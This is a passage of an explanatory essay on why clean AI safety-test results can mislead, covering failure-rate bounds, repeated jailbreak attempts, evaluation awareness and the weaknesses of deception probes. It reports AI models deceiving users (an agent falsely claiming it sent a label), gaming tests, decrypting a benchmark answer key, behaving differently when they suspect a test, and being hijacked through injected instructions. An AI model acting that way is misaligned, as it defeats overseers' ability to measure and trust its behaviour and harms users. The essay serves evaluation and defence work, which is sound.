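The 3/n bound applies only to uses that resemble the trials. Suppose a developer tests a customer-service bot on 100 questions in English, and it passes them all. In actual use, a fifth of the questions are in Spanish, and the bot fails half of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 10 percent, more than three times the 3 percent bound, and testing it on more English questions would not reveal the problem.

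Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption linking the test cases to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures could all come from inputs that the test rarely or never includes. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average word-based similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries, which shows that the suites are a poor sample of ordinary conversation. They may still be a good sample of what attackers write, which is their purpose, but no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

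Small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated how likely several models were to comply. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For a version about how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", the chance was 19 percent. This was the worst of the 25 versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. But a fixed list of test questions contains only one or a few versions of each, and users will write their own.

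### How much a pass should change a belief

A developer usually has some opinion about a model before testing it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows how far a pass should change that opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe:

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

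likelihood ratio = chance that an unsafe model passes ÷ chance that a safe model passes

If an unsafe model is almost as likely to pass the check as a safe one, a pass barely changes the odds that the model is safe.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is unsafe, where an unsafe model fails once in 10,000 uses and a safe one never fails. The odds before the test are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The unsafe model has a 0.9999^100 chance of passing 100 trials, which is 99 percent, and the safe model always passes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99, and the new odds are 0.2475, or a probability of 19.8 percent, so 100 clean trials should barely change the developer's estimate.

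The result depends heavily on how often an unsafe model would fail. The table starts from the same 20 percent belief.

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Chance it passes 100 trials | Belief that the model is unsafe after 100 clean trials | After 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | under 0.001% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | 8.4% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 18.4% | 0.001% |
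| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 19.8% | 8.4% |

A modest test can therefore be very good evidence against a common failure, and Kaur argues that critics of safety testing often overlook this. Kaur's calculations are more demanding than the table because Kaur doesn't assume that a safe model is perfect, and instead compares a model that fails at some rate with one that fails half as often. When the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts lowers the probability of having the worse model from 20 percent to about 2 percent. Even one failure in 520 would favour the better model, because the worse one would fail about five times on average. When the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, however, shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes about 46,000 clean trials.

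The shift in the odds that a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That requires 915 trials if the worse model fails 1 percent of the time and about 92,000 if it fails once in 10,000.

Bayes' rule requires a starting belief, which can be difficult to choose. Statisticians have two standard neutral choices for an unknown rate, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, and they give different results. After 100 clean trials, the average estimated failure rate is 0.98 percent with the uniform prior and 0.50 percent with the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever real information is available, and warns that deliberately cautious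 figures can lead to bad decisions later. For a developer, that information might include how often the previous version failed or how similar models have behaved.

### Repeated attempts

So far, each trial has been one attempt, but an attacker can try again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may fail four times and work on the fifth.

This is the example in garak's documentation. If an attack works on one reply in five, the ordinary attack success rate is 20 percent, which looks mild, but the documentation calls it "a working jailbreak". Garak therefore also reports hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over prompts. For a prompt with n scored replies, c of them successful, the formula is

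hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k replies that contain no success. With one success in five replies, hit@1 is 20 percent, hit@2 is 40 percent and hit@5 is 100 percent.

The 100 percent describes the five replies that garak collected, and another five could turn out differently. If the true chance of success per attempt is 20 percent, five new attempts will include at least one success about 67 percent of the time. A hit@5 of zero is just as uncertain, because five clean replies to a prompt are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with that prompt succeeding as often as 45 percent of the time.

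Repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, such as sending out a login code or running a harmful script, the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25 attempts at each attack.

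Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download, without using a jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, using its most probable words, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Mistakes by the judge that graded the answers probably don't explain most of this result. A false alarm rate of just 1 in 10,000 would flag about 63 percent of perfectly handled requests at least once. But the same judge found no harmful answer to 82 percent of the requests in 10,000 attempts on another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms must be very rare on that model's answers.

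One success in 10,000 attempts is a greater concern when someone is likely to try many times. A customer who asks a bot about a refund will probably ask once or twice, so the ordinary failure rate describes that risk fairly well. Someone trying to extract customer records can run a program that keeps trying overnight. Even for ordinary use, a single reply per prompt is a noisy measurement. *The Instability of Safety (2025)* compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result over 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. The single reply's classification differed from the majority for about 7.5 percent of prompts.

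### Forecasting rare failures

Nobody can run a million tests on every build, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that the model will produce a harmful answer to a given query. This gives them useful information even when the model's answer in the test is harmless.

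Two sets of 100 clean answers get the same result on a pass-or-fail check, but the chance of a harmful answer behind them can be very different. In one set, every query might have had a one in a billion chance of a harmful answer. In the other, a few queries might have had a 5 percent chance, and the developer was lucky that none produced one.

The method focuses on the riskiest queries, because a few unusual queries can account for most of the risk in a large deployment. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for extremes such as record floods, suggests that the top scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it to far more queries than they tested.

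Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 queries, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the misuse forecasts. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Forecasts for the single riskiest query were too low 34 percent of the time, which could lead a developer to release a model that should have been held back. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same advice.

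Later methods need fewer samples to make such estimates. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then reweight the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They need access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a developer who rents a closed model can't use the method. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, need only the results of repeated attacks. They assume that some harmful requests are easier to get through than others, and fit a curve to how success rates vary across requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of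 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

These methods extrapolate to more queries or more attempts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. A forecast based on a test that left out the Spanish-speaking customers would leave them out too.

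In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) addressed this by starting from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, after release, compared the results with real use. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, can be compared with the new method only on disallowed content, such as sexual material. There, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, and the new method 92 percent. However, the new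 method's predictions of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

### What a green result can conceal

When a study reports no harmful events, the medical evidence guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The 3/n rule accounts for the number of patients, but not for poor detection. An AI test can likewise miss a failure even with many trials.

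**The test never covered the failure.** In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good and that a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the evaluations it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

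OpenAI's experience partly supports turning research probes into release checks. It already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. After withdrawing a sycophantic model, it began adding tests for sycophancy. Those tests will help catch the same problem in later models, but not a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure. Developers who use someone else's scanner also rely on its maker's judgment about what could go wrong. CSET notes that the scanner garak concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker uses specially written text to override a model's instructions. A clean result from such a scan is little evidence that an agent won't delete a company's files while trying to help an honest employee.

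**The judge could not score the answers.** Garak leaves unscoreable answers out of the total when it calculates a pass rate. Suppose a scan sends 100 attacks, 90 produce answers the judge can't score, and the model resists the other 10. The pass rate is 100 percent, but the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26 percent, compared with 3 percent if the model had resisted all 100 and every answer had been scored. Garak records the number of unscoreable answers, and its breakdown by attack goal shows 0/0 for a goal with no scoreable answers. A developer who reads the report can therefore spot the problem, but a script that checks only the pass rate will miss it. Promptfoo's sample script ignores timeouts, which could cause the same mistake. There doesn't seem to be a public case of this mistake leading to a harmful release.

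**The attacks were too weak.** CAISI tested for hijacking with AgentDojo, a public suite of simulated workplaces where agents handle email, travel, messaging and banking. The strongest attack in the suite succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A check that allowed a 15 percent success rate would have passed the model. CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the email tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker would not need to know exactly how a company had set up its agent.

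The gap between 11 and 81 percent came entirely from the change in attacks, because the model stayed the same. That model had resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved. The model is now old, and newer ones may resist both sets of attacks better.

**The test conditions differed from deployment.** A bot may be harmless in a bare chat window but dangerous once it has a mailbox, a company's instructions and a payment tool. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own systems, found it hard to reproduce such conditions. "Calculator hacking" is a way for a model to game its training, and it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. With a limit of 10 in 100,000, the model would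 have passed before release and failed afterwards.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the test environment, such as tools that behaved differently. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

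### When a clean result is informative

A clean result is most useful when the developer knows what fault to look for and has seen the test detect it. Suppose the customer-service bot that lost its instruction not to reveal other people's orders reveals one in half of the test conversations. The developer restores the instruction and runs ten new conversations, all clean. If the fault were still there at the same rate, the chance of ten clean conversations would be 1 in 1,024. A developer who had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the repair had failed would now put it at about 0.02 percent. Ten tests are enough here because the fault was so frequent, while 100 were nearly useless for detecting a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses.

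The same approach works for broader tests if the developer can measure their sensitivity. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the problem. A developer can make one by putting a fault back into an application, then check how often the test finds it. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models for their own evaluations but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

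Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a test, because a test that fails every model has perfect sensitivity. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team exercise breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the exercise fails to break a model, the estimated probability that the model is unsafe falls from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. If the exercise instead breaks 85 percent of acceptable models, the same result lowers the probability only to 14 percent. An attack success rate on one model doesn't show which of these exercises produced it.

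An exercise by a skilled tester can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts, but developers have to count it as one trial even if the tester sends 100 messages, because each message is based on the answer to the last. Repeating the trial means starting again, preferably with a different person.

The positive control also has to run under the conditions of the real application, with the same tools, instructions and kinds of user. Otherwise, it shows only how well the test finds the fault under different conditions. Even then, the control can mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual, because the test will catch fewer of its faults than it caught in the control.

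## Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it can bias a pass-or-fail check towards a pass. If a model recognises a share a of the test cases, fails at rate q in those and fails at rate p in the rest, then

measured failure rate = a × q + (1 − a) × p

Suppose a model fails at rate p when it does not suspect a test and at a lower rate q when it does, and that it suspects a test in a fraction a of the check's runs. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there is close to p, so the check understates that rate by about a × (p − q).

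Suppose an application fails in 10 percent of ordinary uses, but recognises 96 percent of test cases and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing would be 0.4 percent, well within a 5 percent limit, and it would have a 67 percent chance of completing 100 cases without a failure. A developer who initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the application failed this often would still put that chance at 14 percent after seeing no failures in 100 cases. If the application had recognised none of the cases, the same result would have lowered the estimate to below 0.001 percent.

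UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is the source of the 96 percent figure. In tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which looks for behaviour such as deception or sabotage, in 96 percent of cases. The rest of the example is a worst case. A model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or behave no differently, so the figure is a rough guide to a but can't be used to estimate p − q.

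### Cues from the task and cues from the setting

Some cues that a scenario is a test come from the task itself, which may give the model unusual authority, let it come across a tempting secret or set it contradictory goals. Others come from the setting, such as a user who behaves as no real customer would, or a tool that lists a file in one reply and can't find it in the next.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. To remove cues that the setting was simulated, they copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But the models could still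 pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were much higher than in the real sessions.

Testers can't just delete such cues, because the temptation is what they want to test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that, in the open models it surveyed, awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was.

Awareness that comes from the task may do less damage than it seems to. If a model meets the same tasks in real use, it will be just as suspicious there, so the test will still represent its behaviour. There is some evidence for this. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake harmful requests from real users for tests. However, when the model answered such requests, it mentioned a test only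 about 1 percent of the time. The argument also doesn't apply to high-stakes jobs that nobody gives to models yet, because there is no real use to compare with the test.

A shop's chatbot is an easier case because its likely failures, such as inventing a refund policy, come up in ordinary conversations. The developer mostly has to worry that the model will recognise the test from its setting.

### Stated and unstated awareness

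Researchers usually measure stated awareness, meaning that the model mentions a possible test in its answer or written reasoning. In the sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 percent of cases without reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. The figures for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

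A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested for this in six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or a test, recorded how the models' internal activity differed within each pair, and used that difference to score new prompts. At each model's best layer, the scores separated benchmark questions from real user conversations better than chance. Yet a judge model found no stated awareness in at least 93.9 percent of the answers to one of the benchmarks. The internal score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 throughout.

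Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in topic, style and length, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences. The researchers doubt this is the main explanation because their 16 pairs were matched. Even so, their results are a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention it.

Measurements of stated awareness are unreliable. Heidari and colleagues first told the judge to grade answers from 0 to 3 and to choose the lower category when in doubt. On that scale, about 3 to 6 percent of answers from the trained Olmo 3 models showed some awareness. When they regraded the same answers from 0 to 100, the share was between 57 and 67 percent. If a check reported 4 percent evaluation awareness, that figure would depend heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions.

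Suppressing a model's mentions of being tested does not necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A 7 percent gap in type-hint use between the two settings remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 percent. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the experiment shows that unstated awareness can drive behaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

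### Making tests more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to remove cues that a scenario is a test. It added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees the result and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Researchers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, deleting wording that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities to misbehave subtler and later.

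The researchers tested these measures on ten target models, using Petri 2.0's two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios alone reduced stated awareness by a median of 21.7 percent, the classifier alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent. These are relative drops, so a model that had mentioned a test in 40 of 100 transcripts would still mention one in about 21 with both measures in place. The researchers had revised the scenarios specifically to make such mentions rarer. They expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

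As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested, especially when the researchers used both. A pass-or-fail check would have recorded this as an improvement. But after reading the transcripts, the researchers thought it more likely that some models had missed or ignored the temptations, which now sat among mundane material.

Suppose 100 audits each contain evidence of fraud, and the model finds it every time and takes drastic action in 20. After the rewrite, the model finds the evidence in only 50 audits and takes drastic action in 10. The measured rate of drastic action falls from 20 to 10 percent, but the model still acts in a fifth of the cases where it notices the fraud. An average score doesn't show this, so the tester also has to record whether the model noticed the evidence in each audit.

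Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real material, including system prompts (a deployed model's standing instructions), tool definitions and code. To measure realism, they repeatedly showed a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript, and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so 50 percent would mean it can't tell the two transcripts apart.

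In the researchers' five main scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 had to fix failing software tests without editing them, although one requirement was impossible to meet. The real material raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the real material alone, reached 15.0 percent when the researchers only rewrote the scenario, and reached 19.3 percent when they did both. Giving the auditor examples of real users' messages did not make simulated chat users much more convincing. So the method seems to work best for routine coding, where real instructions and code make up most of the setting. The exact percentages depend on the comparison set, which had only 25 to 30 real transcripts.

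Petri 3.0's companion tool, Dish, goes further by also using the real deployment software. Anthropic called the result "far more realistic" when it announced the release, but did not report measuring its effect on models' awareness of being tested.

Packaged tools have an advantage here because a developer who points a scanner at a finished application tests it with its real instructions and possibly its real tools. Petri's auditor normally has to invent these. The attack prompts may still be recognisable as attacks, though.

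### Whether awareness changes behaviour

None of this would bias a check if models behaved the same whether or not they suspected a test. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

There is reasonably good evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. When researchers testing Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research group FAR.AI. Altering a model's internal activity can also damage it in other ways, so this result alone is not conclusive. But Heidari and colleagues cite two further studies with similar results. In one, stated awareness of being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In the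 other, reasoning about being in a test made models less likely to take covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found a measurable effect on safety in open models, although its different measures of awareness were barely correlated.

Other results suggest that recognising a test has little or no effect on behaviour. Souly and colleagues noticed that models often mentioned that they might be in a test, then did the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated as the audits became more realistic. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but with large margins of error. In Petri 2.0, most models misbehaved at broadly similar rates with and without the realism measures, even though Claude models' stated awareness of being tested fell by almost half.

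If awareness of being tested had been suppressing a lot of bad behaviour, more realistic tests should have revealed it. This is the best argument that the problem is smaller than it looks, but I would not base a release decision on it. Neither experiment was a clean test. The Petri 2.0 rewrites also made temptations easier to miss, which could have cancelled out an increase in misbehaviour. In the coding audits, the judge still identified the test about two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

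Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes models that comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. The kind of test a model suspects matters too. On one set of harmful requests, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety. After a model attacked real people during a test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warned in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* against dismissing bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought the situation was simulated.

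The difference p − q is positive for some models and tests, negative for others and sometimes close to zero. A bias towards a pass is more worrying in a release check, because it hides failures. No standard correction exists, and even AI companies publish more about how common awareness is than about its effects. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for internal awareness, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. A score that high is meant to show that awareness shaped a concrete choice. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse, an omission cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

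### How packaging makes the problem worse

A packaged check runs the same scenarios on every build, so an implausible user or a broken tool reveals the test every time. A model that recognises one version of a template will probably recognise the other 24 as well.

Many of these scenarios are also public, including the 170 or more built into Petri, so they may end up in later models' training data even if nobody deliberately trains on the test cases. Heidari and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answer key to BrowseComp, a public test of web research, on two of 1,266 problems. In both cases, after an honest search had failed, the model inferred that it was being evaluated and worked out which test it was taking. This was rare, and BrowseComp measures ability rather than safety, but it shows that a model can identify a published test and use that knowledge to get the answers.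 Some website owners have exploited the same weakness by hiding faults from security scanners.

Safeguards may also be switched off. In May 2026, Meridian Labs' documentation listed Petri's realism filter as off by default. When turned on, the filter applies a minimum realism score of 0.6 unless the user sets another threshold. It makes sense to keep the filter optional, because it needs another model to check the auditor's work and can reject scenarios that are odd on purpose. But a developer who runs the standard command runs it without the filter, and the grade doesn't show which setting was used. Petri does score evaluation awareness as one of its 38 dimensions, but a build script that reads only the scores for harmful behaviour will ignore it.

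Test awareness can even undermine regression tests, which are otherwise the soundest use of a packaged check. Suppose two versions of a model both fail 10 percent of the cases they don't recognise as tests and none of the cases they do. If the old version recognises 20 percent of the cases and the new one 60 percent, the measured failure rate falls from 8 to 4 percent, although the new version is no safer in ordinary use. As with judge bias, the risk arises mainly when a developer switches models.

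When a model seems to recognise a test, specialists can attach a warning to their result or withhold it, whereas an automated check would still return a pass or a fail. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotage in its tests, but advised readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because of growing evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

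## Activation probes used as lie detectors

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, its test answers won't reveal much about how it behaves otherwise. An activation probe instead applies a simple formula to the model's internal activity. If that activity differs between honest and deceptive answers, the probe could detect a lie that the text alone wouldn't reveal, and a build script could print "deception: pass" beside its other results.

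Probes also add little computation, because the model computes its internal activity anyway. But they need access to that activity, so a developer who rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider's probe.

### How a probe works

At each layer of a language model, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), describes a common way to build a deception probe from these numbers, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers present a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, as the model's answer twice, instructing the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a deceptive person in the other. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe uses only the activations for a fragment like "The blue whale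 is the", which could still become true or false. The fragment is the same in both versions, so any difference in its activations has to come from the instructions.

The researchers then fit a logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two groups. It finds a list of weights w and a constant b that give deceptive examples high scores and honest ones low scores:

score = w·h + b

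Here h is the list of activations, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. For example, with two activations, if h = (0.5, 0.3), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.4, the score w·h + b is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the current activations lie along it.

An answer has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token answer contain a lie and score 5 each, and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer answer is then more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score.

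Finally, someone has to choose a threshold. Researchers often run the probe on ordinary honest answers and pick the score that only 1 percent of them exceed. The probe flags any new answer above that score.

### What AUROC leaves out

Papers usually report a probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of deceptive cases caught against the share of honest cases flagged at every threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

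A developer uses only one threshold, and two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently at that threshold. Suppose half of the deceptive cases score higher than every honest case on probe A, and the other half score higher than 90 percent of the honest cases. On probe B, every deceptive case scores higher than exactly 95 percent of the honest cases. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.95. If the developer allows 1 percent false alarms, A catches half of the deceptive cases and B catches none. At 6 percent, A still catches half and B catches all of them.

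Real detectors can behave like probe B. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activity. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of jailbreaks against Llama 2. It caught 11 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent, and all of them at 7.6 percent. A simple linear probe on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.950 across 12 jailbreak families, but caught only 36 percent of attacks at a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

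In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with deception. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressure such as a corrupted file or an order from someone in authority. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created a text file with the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A judge model compared the agents' reports to users with records of what the agents had seen and done.

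The researchers then trained a probe to detect explicit false claims. On 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts from Gemini agents, its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false alarms, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive transcripts (18.9 percent). At 2 percent it caught 21 (56.8 percent), and at 5 percent it caught all 37. Because there were so few deceptive transcripts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 56.8 percent figure runs from about 41 to 71 percent.

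These false-alarm rates also understate how often an honest transcript would be flagged. Zhang and colleagues counted catches per transcript but false alarms per turn, and the agents' transcripts averaged 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 2 percent rate per turn would mean flagging about 28 percent of honest transcripts. The true figure is probably lower, since turns in the same transcript tend to be similar.

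The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe could therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but not anything that Gemini represented internally and didn't write.

### When deception is rare

Suppose an application has 100,000 conversations, and the model deceives the user in 1 of every 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table applies the AgentDecept rates to whole conversations, an assumption that favors the probe.

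| False-alarm rate | Deceptive conversations caught (of 100) | Missed | Honest conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 81 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 43 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 0 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

At the middle setting, about 3 percent of the flags are correct, and the probe misses 43 percent of the deceptive conversations. The stricter setting makes the flags less reliable because it removes two-thirds of the correct flags but only half of the false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct while the probe still catches 57 percent of the deceptive conversations, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 1,750.

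The same probe would look much better on its own test data, where 37 of 332 transcripts are deceptive. At the same rates, it would raise 21 correct flags and about 6 false ones, so 78 percent of its flags would be right. That share is higher because deception is over 100 times as common in the test data, not because the probe performs better.

A probe like this could still help someone who reads transcripts. The 2,055 flagged conversations include 57 deceptive ones, while a random sample of the same size would include about two. The probe works much worse as a build check. If any flag stops the build, a model that is honest in all 200 test conversations has a 98 percent chance of failing. The team will probably raise the threshold until the builds pass, and at the 1 percent setting the probe already misses four in five deceptive conversations.

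### Thresholds that do not carry over

A threshold chosen for a 1 percent false alarm rate gives that rate only on text similar to the text used to set it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on probes that monitor AI agents, states formally that the guarantee holds only if the calibration and deployment cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

Tehabsim and colleagues set detector thresholds to give 5 percent false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The linear probe flagged between 12 and 26 percent of these prompts, depending on the model and the set of users. When the researchers reset the thresholds using real prompts, false alarms fell to roughly the intended rate, but catch rates fell too. On the model Vicuna, the linear probe's average catch rate dropped from 77 to 40 percent.

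A mistake in the calibration code can also make a probe's reported catch rate misleading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with 1 percent false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at UK AISI and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate was 73.2 percent. A developer who had installed the probe with its original threshold would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

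### What a probe learns to detect

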